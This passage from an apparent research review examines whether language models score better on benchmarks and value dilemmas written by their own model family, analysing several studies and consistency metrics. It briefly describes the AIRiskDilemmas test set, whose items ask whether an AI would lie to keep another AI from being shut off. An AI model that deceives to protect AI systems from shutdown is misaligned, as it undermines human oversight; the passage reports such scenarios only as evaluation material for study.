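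| Family | Gap between own and other items (points) | Average score of all respondents on the family's items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.61 | 89.6 |
| Gemini | +1.77 | 90.7 |
| Doubao | +1.49 | 89.4 |
| Llama | +1.00 | 90.2 |
| DeepSeek | +0.70 | 88.2 |
| Grok | +0.15 | 88.0 |
| Qwen | −3.14 | 84.6 |
| Claude | −9.10 | 85.7 |

The two families with negative gaps wrote the two hardest sets. Qwen's items were about 4.2 points harder than the average of the other seven sets. Adding those points back changes Qwen's gap from −3.1 to about +1.1. The same adjustment leaves every other family except Claude between −1.2 and +1.1. The adjustment is approximate because the difficulty figures cover only the items that a program could score.

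Claude's gap shrinks to about −6 points. This gap comes from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering 243 of its own items, so the margin of error is about ±5 points. Claude may have done worse on its own items for some reason other than their difficulty, but a single suite is weak evidence for that.

Averaging over families reduces the effect of differences in difficulty. A hard set lowers the gap of the family that wrote it and raises the other families' gaps by the same total amount, so these changes cancel if every family has equal weight. The average of the eight gaps, −0.6, is a better estimate of the effect of a family match than any single gap in the table, although Claude's result alone makes the average negative.

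In *DynamicMCPBench*, a benchmark for software agents, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks that require external tools such as databases and file stores. A model solves a task only if all three of its attempts succeed. Models from several families produced the tasks, and the largest contributor supplied 18 per cent of the full collection. Among the models whose families had produced tasks, the own-family gap had a mean of +0.5 points and a median of −0.2, although some individual gaps were much larger.

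The average gap was only +0.5 points, yet GLM-5.1 solved 71.9 per cent of its own family's tasks and 46.4 per cent of the rest, a gap of 25.5 points, and GPT-5.4 mini had a gap of 28.2. Other models must therefore have had negative gaps. Even if the average includes all 24 models, their gaps add up to just 12 points. These two contribute 53.7, so the others must total about −42 or lower.

The large gaps could still be differences in difficulty. Across all 24 models, the success rate was 39 per cent on tasks that need one or two tool calls in sequence and 13 per cent on those that need five or more. A family that produced mostly short tasks could therefore have a gap of more than 20 points without any home-field advantage. One could test this by comparing the other models' scores on tasks from GLM's family with their scores on the remaining tasks. If they also scored about 25 points higher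 on tasks from GLM's family, GLM-5.1 would have no home-field advantage.

The average of +0.5 is less affected by difficulty, although the difficulty terms cancel only partly because some families have several respondents and others have one. The average is also imprecise because the gaps vary widely. If the models are independent, two gaps above 25 points imply a margin of error of at least 3 points either way, and more if fewer than 24 models entered the average. An advantage of a few points would fit these results.

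Kamiński and colleagues then recalculated the ranking without each model's own-family tasks. The new ranking correlated at 0.997 with the original, and GLM-5.1 dropped from second place to third. But the ranking had little chance to change. GLM-5.1's three scores imply that only about 15 per cent of its tasks came from its own family, so even a gap of 25.5 points added just 3.9 points to its total, and the models' totals range from 7 to 51 per cent. Having many families write the tasks limits how much an advantage can change the ranking, but it doesn't show that there is no advantage. Removing different tasks for different models also lets task difficulty affect the comparison again. If GLM's tasks were easy for every model, GLM-5.1 lost easy tasks that its rivals kept.

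### How filtering can reverse the sign

Researchers rarely keep every item that a model writes. If they select items based on whether a particular model can solve them, they directly change that model's score.

Suppose model A writes 1,000 items, and A and B each solve 800 of them, so neither has an advantage. Of the 200 that A fails, B solves 100. If the researchers keep only the items that A fails, and A gives the same answers again, A scores 0 and B scores 50 per cent. If they keep only the items that A solves, A scores 100 per cent and B scores 87.5 per cent. The filter alone makes A look much worse than B in the first case and somewhat better in the second.

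A regression with terms for ability and difficulty doesn't correct for this. If B's items go through the same filter with B in A's place, each model loses points only on its own set. The same-family term measures exactly that pattern, so the filter's effect appears as a negative home-field advantage.

Yoa and colleagues used a filter of this kind. One copy of the generator wrote an item, another checked that it was clear and fair, and a third tried to solve it. If the third succeeded, the first wrote a harder version, and this repeated until the solver failed or a set number of rounds had passed. The final sets therefore contain many items on which the generator's own model had failed once.

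On the first drafts, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B each scored highest of all twelve models on the set they had written. On the final items, none of the four generators came first on its own set. For the four generators alone, the contrast between own and other items fell from +1.6 points on the first drafts to −0.5 on the final items.

Each of those figures has a margin of error of up to about 2 points, so the fall could be partly chance. But a fall is what we would expect from the filter, and the contrast for the eight other models rose from 0.6 to 2.9, though that rise comes entirely from three models that did badly throughout. The filter also did not limit the set to items that GPT-4o reliably fails, since GPT-4o still answered 72 per cent of its own final set correctly.

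Yoa and colleagues also ran the process with a different model in each role. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the items, GPT-4o checked them and Gemini 2.0 Flash tried to solve them. Yoa and colleagues compared seven models' accuracy on this set with their average on the four original sets, and they see no systematic change. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures shaped the items, fell by 4.4 points, the largest drop, while the other six models fell by 0.6 on average. GPT-4o, which had judged the items clear, rose by 1.6, the largest gain. With only one such set this may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the solver and the checker can matter even when neither wrote the items.

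Kamiński and colleagues selected in the opposite direction, keeping only tasks that a model had solved. An agent first completed a task on live systems, and a model then turned the successful run into a test item. During the test, respondents receive recorded replies from the original run, and any tool call without a recorded match returns an error. A respondent that approaches the task as the original agent did is less likely to get these errors. Both the selection and the recorded replies should help respondents from the agent's own family, which makes the small average gap more surprising. Models from different families may approach these tasks in much the same way.

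### Where the positive and null results part

Wrong answer keys explain much of the disagreement, since they were the main source of the bias that Yuan and colleagues measured. *BenchBench* removed items that its checks flagged as having a wrong or ambiguous answer. Two human raters then examined 146 items from a mixed sample and found a fatal flaw in five. With most of the wrong keys removed, the remaining advantage should be a few points at most, and the null studies could have missed an advantage of about that size.

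Similarities within a model family also matter less on tasks that a program can verify. In DevBench, any code that passes the tests counts as correct, however it is written, but in RankJudge the respondent's answer had to match the generator's own classification of each flaw. Finding the odd sentence in a passage also takes judgement, and the four generators' gain of 1.6 points on their first drafts is slight evidence of an advantage on such tasks.

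Language also matters. Xu and colleagues found a translation advantage that nearly disappeared in English, and the studies that found little or no advantage mostly use English, Chinese or programming languages, which current models write fluently. RankJudge shows an advantage even in fluent English, but its generators answered their own items and GPT-5.5 also screened the published set, neither of which happened in DevBench.

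Some of these explanations have stronger evidence than others. The effects of keys and language were each tested by direct comparison within a single study. The evidence on verifiable tasks comes from comparing separate studies, which also used different models and material. The arithmetic behind filtering is certain, but the only measurements of its effect are the small differences reported by Yoa and colleagues.

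## Which causes of the advantage carry over to dilemmas?

On ability tests, most of the advantage comes from wrong answer keys, which dilemmas don't have, so that cause doesn't carry over. A model could still do better on its own family's dilemmas because the phrasing is familiar, because the scenario names the considerations it relies on, or because the generator set the stakes at a level that makes the choice easy for that family. Researchers have measured the effects of phrasing, mostly on questions with right answers. The evidence on considerations and stakes is indirect, and most of what follows about their effects is conjecture.

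### How an answer key can return

Wrong answer keys can't create an advantage if a researcher measures only how consistently a respondent chooses between two actions, because that measure uses no key. The problem returns in full if the generator marks one action as preferable and the researcher counts how often respondents agree. Models would still match their own keys better, on average, than one another's, because the proof by Yuan and colleagues doesn't require any answer to be correct. The gap may well be larger for dilemmas than for mathematics. Strong models tend to agree on a mathematics problem because they all find the right answer, and a better model can correct a bad key. Two models that weigh privacy and care differently have no such reason to agree, and their keys contain no mistake for a third model to correct.

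Labels that say which value each action serves can have a similar effect. Suppose two respondents always choose the action they see as honest over the one they see as caring. The first agrees with the generator's labels in 90 of 100 dilemmas, and the second agrees in 75. In the rest, the action the respondent sees as honest is labeled "care" and the other is labeled "honesty". The researcher will record 90 choices of honesty for the first respondent and 75 for the second, so the first will look more principled even though both followed the same rule every time.

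The proof covers part of this example. If models labelled the actions themselves, they would agree with their own labels more often, on average, than with another model's. The example also assumes that a respondent's choices follow from how it would label the actions. This is conjecture, since a respondent might choose an action for reasons that have little to do with either label.

### Is familiar text easier to answer?

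A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Perplexity measures how surprising the model finds the words that actually come next. For a text of $N$ words,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it had to guess among ten equally likely words each time. The average surprise per text, when respondent $r$ reads what generator $g$ wrote, is

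$$H(g) + D(g \,\|\, r).$$

Here $H(g)$ is how unpredictable the generator's writing is to the generator itself, and $D$ measures how far the respondent's predictions are from the generator's. $D$ is never negative, and is zero when the predictions are identical. So no other model can predict a text better, on average, than the model that wrote it. This guarantee is weaker in a real test, because the generator wrote the dilemma from an instruction that the respondent isn't given.

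A prompt that surprises a model less (has lower perplexity) does not necessarily get better answers. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) compared about 100 or more wordings of the instruction for each of several tasks. When the largest OPT model, an early open model from Meta, sorted news articles by topic, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77. For film reviews, it was slightly positive. Choosing low-perplexity wordings raised accuracy by about 2 points on average. *The language of prompting* (2023) found no correlation between a prompt's perplexity and performance.

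Newer work hasn't settled the question. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) reports that Qwen and Llama models solve more of the math problems that have lower perplexity, meaning the text is less surprising to the model. But this result compares different problems, and those with higher perplexity may be harder. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) controlled for this better by keeping the structure of logic problems and replacing their words with nonsense. Perplexity rose from about 10 to about 30, but performance did not change consistently across models.

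### Rewording by the respondent itself

A more direct test is to let one model reword a question and compare how that model and others then answer it. *Rephrase and Respond* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an early version of this test, asked models to rephrase and expand a question before answering it. GPT-4 improved on all ten tasks. But Vicuna, a much weaker model, did consistently, if only slightly, better with GPT-4's clearer rephrasings than with its own. On a test of common sense, for example, it scored 55.0 per cent with GPT-4's rephrasings and 51.4 with its own.

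Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide more recent data in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from four public benchmarks, two factual and two mathematical, and discarded any version that changed the meaning. Thirteen models, including GPT-4.1-mini, then answered the originals and the new versions. The researchers weren't looking for a home-field advantage, but one should appear as a smaller loss of accuracy for GPT-4.1-mini, and perhaps for other models in its family. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original wording to all the wordings together.

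| Respondents | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.5 | −2.4 | −5.3 | −4.4 | −3.2 |
| Three other GPT models | −1.8 | −1.6 | −4.2 | −2.1 | −2.4 |
| Nine Llama and Qwen models | −0.3 | −0.1 | −5.6 | −3.0 | −2.2 |

GPT-4.1-mini lost slightly more accuracy than the unrelated models. The first column is uninformative because most Llama and Qwen models answered almost none of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so their scores could barely fall. The mathematics columns are a fairer comparison, and GPT-4.1-mini shows no clear gain there either. A small gain could go undetected, since the effect of wording that Yuan and colleagues measured in mathematics would be less than 2 points here. The models may also have seen the original questions in training, and those that memorized them best would lose the most from any rewording.

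A drop in accuracy on a rival's wording isn't enough to establish a home-field advantage, because a model can also lose accuracy on its own wording. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini lost about 5 points on GSM8K when the problems were reworded in its own style. An unfamiliar style therefore may not be the cause of the drop reported in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), where Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B each lost 6 to 10 points on paraphrased science questions.

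Consistency matters more than accuracy for dilemmas, and on consistency the same data are more favourable to a home-field advantage. Faghih and colleagues counted how often a model's answer to the original question differed from its most common answer across all the wordings. For GPT-4.1-mini, the two differed on 2.7 per cent of GSM8K questions and 4.1 per cent of MATH-500 questions, the lowest rates of all thirteen models. But it was also the most accurate model on the original versions of both benchmarks, and accurate models tend to be more consistent. By a stricter measure, whether a model was right on some wordings and wrong on others, GPT-4.1 was more consistent than GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K, and a Qwen model was more consistent on MATH-500. Because only one model did the rewording, ability explains these results just as well as familiarity does.

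In a second experiment, Faghih and colleagues had seven models write their own paraphrases of factual questions and then answer them. Six gave more correct answers, but most of those also gave many more wrong ones. GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 9.2 to 12.3 per cent correct and from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent incorrect, because it declined far fewer questions. If the same thing happens with dilemmas, a model might hedge or refuse less often, and so choose an action more often, when its own family wrote the scenario. That would change which dilemmas remain after the researcher removes refusals, even if the model's priorities stayed the same.

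The wording of the options can also change which one a model chooses. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) replaced only the correct option in multiple-choice science questions with the paraphrase that scored highest. Accuracy rose by about 8 per cent for a model with 1 billion parameters and by about 14 per cent for models with 3 and 8 billion. Rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 per cent. In a dilemma, the generator words both actions, so familiarity should help both about equally. But if the generator describes the action it favours more naturally, other models in its family may choose that action more often. They would then look more consistent and rank the value attached to that action higher. This is conjecture, but even slightly uneven wording could have this effect.

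### Recognising one's own text

A model might treat its own writing differently because it recognises the text as its own. Early evidence on whether models can do this conflicted. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to pick out their own text, while Davidson and colleagues found that models instead picked the answer they thought best. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) then tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on a thousand short texts and a thousand longer ones. When asked which of the ten had written a text, the models were right about 10 or 11 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. They named a GPT or Claude model in at least 94 per cent of their answers, although those families had written only 40 per cent of the texts.

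A respondent may still process its own text differently even if it cannot name the author. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models from different families answer the same 20 prompts. Each model then read all the answers, and the researchers measured the entropy of its next-word predictions, which is higher when the predictions are spread over more words. Every model had lower entropy on its own text than on any other model's. The difference was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats for those with about 70 billion, which is like having 10 to 33 per cent fewer equally likely next words.

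For Llama-3.1-70B, the effect also appeared when the text was in the user's part of the conversation, where a dilemma would normally appear. Asvin G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal signal of how surprising the latest word was. When they artificially increased that signal, the model's predictions became less certain. They therefore measured one way that familiar text can lead to more confident predictions. They did not measure whether the models answered questions about their own text more accurately or consistently, and the texts were replies rather than test questions.

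The effect may be weaker on dilemmas. Entropy was lowest when a model both wrote and read in its default assistant voice, and somewhat higher when it wrote as one character and read as another. A generator often writes a dilemma in the voice of a worried employee or parent, which the respondent then reads as an assistant. The experiment also compared models from different families, so it can't show whether a sibling's text produces the same drop in entropy. If phrasing does give siblings an advantage, having an unrelated model reword the dilemmas without changing the facts should remove it.

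### The same conflict written twice

If the advantage comes from a scenario's content, rewording the scenario would not remove it. In both of the invented dilemmas below, caring for a flatmate conflicts with respecting his privacy.

> Tom has told his flatmate Nadia in confidence that he has stopped taking his antidepressants. He is an adult and knows the risks. He has missed a few days of work but says he is managing. His mother rings to ask how he is. Should Nadia keep what he told her private, or tell his mother?

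> Tom has stopped taking his antidepressants and has hardly left his room for a week. Only his flatmate Nadia knows, and she has promised to say nothing. His mother, who looked after him during a breakdown two years ago, rings to ask how he is. Should Nadia tell his mother, or say that he is fine?

The dilemmas differ in the considerations they mention. The version in which Tom "knows the risks" indicates that he can make his own decisions. The version with the breakdown leaves that open but describes his mother's past role and Nadia's promise. A respondent whose answer depends mainly on whether Tom is competent to decide has to guess in the second version. Its guess may change when the researcher swaps the options, which would lower its consistency. If models from one family tend to give weight to the same considerations, a generator from that family will tend to include the relevant details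 in the text. Its siblings then have the information they need, while a rival that gives more weight to the mother's role has to guess.

The best evidence for this idea comes from models that judge answers. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), replacing words with synonyms made judges worse at recognising their own answers and less likely to prefer them. The researchers then had each judge reword its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected recognition to fall further, but it rose, and so did self-preference. They concluded that the judges had identified their own answers by meaning once style no longer helped. When the researchers paired a competitor's correct answer with an explanation the judge had written, the three stronger judges became more likely to choose that answer. If respondents react to dilemmas in the same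 way, they may favour an action when the scenario gives the reasons they would have given.

Among tests of ability, the closest measurement is the small effect that Yuan and colleagues attribute to a model's choice of questions. RankJudge is closer to dilemmas because its respondents had to classify flaws in the same way as the generator. Its generators gained far more than other models in their families, so shared concepts may help the model that wrote the test more than the rest of its family.

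### Stakes, options and the point of balance

The generator also sets how much is at stake in Nadia's dilemmas and what she can do, and the two versions differ in both. Tom has missed a few days of work in one version, while in the other he may be having a second breakdown. Protecting his privacy requires only silence in the first but a lie in the second, so a respondent that chooses care in the second may be doing so to avoid lying. Neither version lets Nadia talk to Tom before she decides, though many respondents would probably prefer that.

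Some evidence suggests that generators choose material to suit their own abilities. Xu and colleagues had models write texts for translation, either alone or with their own translations, and compared the results. When Gemini had to supply a translation too, the average error score on its Bemba texts fell from 8.49 to 2.73, apparently because it avoided sentences it couldn't translate. GPT's and Claude's scores improved by much less. A generator that has to describe each action's values and consequences might likewise avoid conflicts it can't set out neatly.

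However, easier texts did not give the models that wrote them a larger advantage. When the models also graded the Bemba translations, the average bias was −0.47 of a place with the model translation and −0.51 without it. The safer choice of sentences seems to have made the test easier for every model. Similarly, a dilemma with mild consequences may be easy for every model. A home-field advantage requires a conflict that the generator's family finds easier to settle than other families do.

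A simple model shows when this could happen. Let $s$ be how serious the harm would be if Nadia kept quiet, and let $t_r$ be the level at which respondent $r$ switches from privacy to care. Suppose that it chooses care with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-t_r)}}.$$

When asked the same question twice, a model that chooses one option with probability $p$ makes the same choice both times with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. That probability is 50 per cent at the model's switching point and 79 per cent two units away. If a generator writes conflicts two units from its family's switching point, other models in the family will look consistent, while a model from another family whose switching point is at that level of harm will look as if it is guessing.

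But researchers usually ask for difficult dilemmas with two defensible options, which could reverse the result. A generator following this instruction will aim for a conflict it finds evenly balanced, which puts $s$ near its own family's switching point. Its siblings would then make the same choice only about half the time, while a rival two units away would do so 79 per cent of the time. Filtering out items that the generator can solve has a similar effect, but the instruction alone is enough here. So shared priorities could produce either an advantage or a disadvantage, depending on how well the generator balances the dilemma. The formula and numbers are only an illustration, and real respondents weigh more than one kind of harm.

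### Should the effect be small in English?

There is a good argument that the advantage should shrink on dilemmas. Dilemmas have no answer key, which removes the largest measured cause, and what remained in the tests by Yuan and colleagues was at most about 5 per cent of the average score. The translation advantage that Xu and colleagues measured nearly vanished in English, the language of most dilemma sets. They also found that, in English, each pair of models differed in vocabulary diversity by less than 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 to 1.5 in the languages the models knew badly. Without a distinctive style to recognise, a respondent has less to gain from its family's writing. Siblings also gained little or nothing on DevBench's coding problems. None of these measurements comes from dilemmas, however.

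But priorities shape a dilemma more than they shape a mathematics problem. Changing a train's speed in a word problem changes the correct answer for every respondent, whereas making Tom's illness more serious may lead one model family to switch from privacy to care while another still chooses privacy. The same-family contrast measures this interaction between a dilemma's details and the respondent's priorities. A comparison of vocabulary would miss it, since Nadia's two dilemmas use much the same range of words. Sibling models might also share priorities without sharing a style, particularly if their developer trained them towards the same standards of conduct. DevBench couldn't detect shared priorities, because a program either passes its tests or fails.

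The argument for a small effect is convincing for phrasing. Familiar wording in fluent English probably changes consistency by no more than a point or two, and GPT-4.1-mini gained no accuracy from its own wording. The argument is much weaker for considerations and stakes, because the ability tests held the correct answer fixed while the generator's choices varied. In a dilemma, the generator's choice of considerations and stakes can change the answer, which could make its family look either more or less consistent than its rivals.

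## How could an advantage show when no answer is right?

Because the dilemmas have no correct answers, value studies measure how often a model agrees with itself, how well its choices fit one ranking of values, how it reacts to relevant facts, how closely it follows a written specification, or how often it declines to choose. A model could score better on any of these measures when its own family wrote the dilemmas, even if its values were identical to its rival's. LitmusValues, the study by Chiu and colleagues that used dilemmas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reports figures that look like such an advantage, but its design can't rule out simpler explanations.

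### Agreement across rewordings and contexts

A researcher can present a dilemma in $k$ versions and calculate how often two versions get the same choice. If $n_1$ versions lead the respondent to the first action and $n_2$ to the second, its agreement on that dilemma is

$$\frac{n_1(n_1-1)+n_2(n_2-1)}{k(k-1)}.$$

A respondent that picks the same action in four of five versions of a dilemma scores 0.6. Even if its priorities are firm, it may lose the other 0.4 because the fifth version obscures a fact it relies on. This may happen less often when a model from the same family wrote all five versions.

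Raw agreement overstates consistency, because guessing also produces some agreement. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) reports that at least four of five paraphrases got the same answer in 75.9 per cent of cases. Tossing a coin between two options would produce that level of agreement in 37.5 per cent of cases.

Changing the context is a harder test than changing the wording. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), changing the deployment context significantly shifted a model's decisions in 37 per cent of comparisons, while changing the wording did so in 10 per cent. Repeating an identical prompt tests very little. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues set models to always give their most probable answer and describe the resulting value rankings as highly stable across identical runs. But with that setting, a model that leans towards privacy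 by 51 to 49 picks privacy on every run.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha corrects agreement for chance. It is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the ratings at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Researchers devised it for human raters, but the "raters" can also be contexts, each of which yields a ranking of one model's values. Here is an invented case with three values, where 1 is the top rank.

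| Value | Rank in healthcare dilemmas | Rank in education dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 1 | 1 |
| Honesty | 2 | 3 |
| Care | 3 | 2 |

The squared differences between the two contexts' ranks are 0 for privacy, 1 for honesty and 1 for care, so their average is $D_o = 2/3$. The average squared difference across all pairs of the six ranks in the table is $D_e = 1.6$. Alpha is therefore $1 - 0.667/1.6 = 0.58$.

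Suppose this respondent really ranks honesty above care everywhere, but a few confusing education dilemmas reversed the measured order in that domain. With clearer dilemmas, its alpha would have been 1. So a generator that writes education dilemmas that are clear to other models in its family could raise their alpha without changing their priorities.

### Elo rankings and how well choices fit them

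In an Elo ranking, a value wins a match when the respondent picks the action that serves it. Before a match between values $A$ and $B$ with ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of $A$ is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

After the match, $A$'s rating becomes $R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$, and $B$'s rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets how far one result can move a rating.

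In this example, three values start at 1000, with $K = 32$. Privacy beats honesty, which moves privacy to 1016 and honesty to 984. Honesty then beats care, which raises honesty to 1000.7 and lowers care to 983.3. The last match is between privacy and care.

| Value | Rating if privacy beats care | Rating if care beats privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 1030.5 | 998.5 |
| Honesty | 1000.7 | 1000.7 |
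| Care | 968.8 | 1000.8 |

The ratings spread out in the middle column, where the three choices follow one order, but fall within about two points of each other in the last column, where the choices form a cycle. Care still has the highest Elo rating there, by less than a tenth of a point. If a study published only the ranks, readers couldn't see how little they mean.

A simple measure of fit is the share of choices in which the higher-rated value won:

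$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[R_{\text{chosen},i} > R_{\text{rejected},i}\right].$$

The count is 3 out of 3 in the middle column and 1 out of 3 in the last. One odd result made the difference, and it could have come from a badly worded dilemma or from a label the respondent wouldn't have used. If dilemmas written by the respondent's own model family produce fewer such results, its ratings will spread further apart and it will seem to have clearer priorities.

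Real dilemmas complicate this because each action usually serves several values, and in LitmusValues every value on the chosen side gets a win. The ratings also depend on the order of the matches. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the same dilemmas, bootstraps the ratings by recalculating them on many random resamples of the matches.

### The figures from LitmusValues

LitmusValues is a procedure for ranking a model's values using a set of dilemmas called AIRiskDilemmas. Chiu and colleagues began with 1,040 yes-or-no questions about how an advanced AI would behave, such as whether it would lie to keep another AI from being shut off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each question into ten dilemmas in different settings, with its earlier attempts in the prompt to avoid repetition. The researchers sampled 3,000 of these dilemmas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also listed the values behind each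 action and sorted them into 16 classes, which came from principles Anthropic and OpenAI had published for their models.

Chiu and colleagues measured consistency by comparing the values that a model's choices revealed in five of the most common contexts. They also asked models directly which of two values matters more, using five question templates of their own, and measured consistency across the templates. They report alpha for two models.

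| Respondent | Choices in dilemmas by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Stated values in template questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.762 | 0.550 |
| GPT-4o | 0.692 | 0.629 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is more consistent than GPT-4o on dilemmas written by another Claude model, but less consistent on the template questions, which no Claude model wrote. A home-field advantage would produce this pattern. Claude's alpha is 0.212 higher on the dilemmas than on the template questions, while GPT-4o's is 0.063 higher, a difference of 0.149.

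That difference doesn't isolate the effect of the family match, because the two columns differ in much more than who wrote the items. The dilemmas involve choosing an action in a story, while the template questions are about abstract words. Alpha measures consistency across settings in one column and across phrasings in the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may be more consistent than GPT-4o when it has to act and less consistent when it has to describe itself, in which case it would also lead on dilemmas written by GPT-4o. This set can't be used to test that, because one model wrote all the dilemmas.

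The gap on the dilemmas is also modest. Chiu and colleagues don't say what data they used to calculate alpha. If they used the ranks of the 16 values, as in the invented example, a value typically moves 3.2 places between contexts at an alpha of 0.762 and 3.6 places at 0.692. They give no margin of error for either alpha.

Their appendices don't test whether the results depend on which model wrote the dilemmas. One appendix repeats the template questions with definitions of the values added, which barely changes the rankings, and another examines how Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasons through 30 dilemmas. The stated limitations are that Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have passed on a cultural bias and that the dilemmas are only in English.

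However, the appendices print the Elo ratings of 28 models, which allow a rough check. Among the Claude and GPT models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the widest spread, 315 points, from 1168 for privacy to 853 for creativity. If we take the Elo formula at face value, privacy would win 86 per cent of contests between the two. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the dilemmas, has a spread of only 247 points, less than GPT-4.1 (256) or a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters (272).

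If a model found dilemmas much easier to answer in line with one ranking because it had written them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have gained at least as much as its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings have an ordinary spread, which suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is decisive for some other reason. This counts slightly against a large advantage, but the evidence is weak because nobody knows how widely Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings would spread on another generator's dilemmas.

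### Firm principles or easy dilemmas?

A respondent can be consistent because most of the dilemmas aren't really dilemmas. Suppose that a share $s$ of them have one obviously better action, that this is the first action as often as the second, and that the respondent tosses a coin on the rest. When it answers two versions of each dilemma, its choices differ in $(1-s)/2$ of them. Chance alone would make them differ in half, so

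$$\alpha \approx 1 - \frac{(1-s)/2}{1/2} = s.$$

If 70 per cent of the dilemmas were easy, a respondent with no principles for the hard ones would have an alpha of 0.7. The correction for chance doesn't prevent this, because it removes only the agreement that comes from favouring one action throughout the test.

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found that a model's consistency depends on the topic. They had GPT-4 write questions on more than 300 topics and measured how much a model's answers shifted between related questions. The chat version of Llama 3 hardly shifted on women's rights but shifted nearly as much as the measure allows on euthanasia, so how consistent it looked would depend on which topics the generator favoured. Across the test, Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on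 controversial ones. GPT-4o, the only respondent from the generator's family, had the smallest gap, at about 17 per cent. This could be a slight home-field advantage on controversial topics, but GPT-4o may equally have been the most consistent model regardless of who wrote the questions.

The measure itself can also reward having no opinion. Moore and colleagues compare the probabilities that a model gives to each answer using the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

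$$D_{JS}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q),$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A result of 0 means identical probabilities. A respondent that supports a policy with probability 0.95 in one wording and 0.60 in another gives the same answer both times, and its divergence is 0.14. One that moves from 0.55 to 0.45 changes sides, yet its divergence is only 0.007. This may partly explain why Moore and colleagues found base models, which have had no training as assistants, to be more consistent than chat models.

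AIRiskDilemmas may contain many one-sided dilemmas. The prompt asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for dilemmas that are hard to decide and have no definite answer, but Chiu and colleagues do not report checking whether it wrote them that way. Their human annotators rated 150 dilemmas, but only on whether the listed values supported each action. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th out of 16 values when asked directly, but first in their choices. Most of the 28 models also give privacy their highest rating. Chiu and colleagues suggest this is because developers train their models to protect privacy. Another possible explanation is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to write privacy conflicts in which the intrusion is hard to defend.

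The format of the dilemmas also makes it easy to appear consistent. The first action is always to do something and the second is not to do it, and in the examples that Chiu and colleagues print, the first is often dubious, such as downplaying a risk in a report. A model that always declined to act would get a similar value ranking in every context without weighing the options. Shuffling the answer positions, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* does, corrects for a preference for the option listed first but not for a preference for inaction.

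None of this amounts to a home-field advantage unless the dilemmas are easier for the generator's family than for others.

### Sensitivity to relevant facts

A respondent with sensible priorities should change its choice when an important fact changes. A researcher can write each dilemma with and without the fact and take the difference in how often the respondent picks a given action:

$$\Delta = P(\text{care} \mid \text{fact present}) - P(\text{care} \mid \text{fact absent}).$$

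RoleConflictBench reports a score of this general kind, based on how urgent each side of a conflict is.

In the earlier example, Nadia must decide whether to tell Tom's mother that he has stopped his medication. Suppose that two respondents, the generator's sibling and a rival, weigh privacy and care identically. In half the dilemmas of this type, learning that someone is in danger would switch them from privacy to care. The generator conveys the danger indirectly, for instance by mentioning that Tom has given away his guitar. If the sibling picks up such hints in 90 per cent of dilemmas and the rival in 60 per cent, their sensitivity scores will be 45 and 30 points. The researcher may conclude that the rival cares less about danger, when it only missed more of the hints.

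It is useful to measure sensitivity as well as consistency because a model that always picks the same action scores perfectly on consistency but zero on sensitivity. If models scored higher on both when answering dilemmas from their own family, better understanding of the dilemmas would be a more likely cause than rigid choices.

### Agreement with a written specification

Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and a researcher can count how often a respondent's choices match what such a document requires. If the document ranks $n$ values, the researcher can compare that ranking with the one inferred from the choices, using Spearman's rank correlation:

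$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

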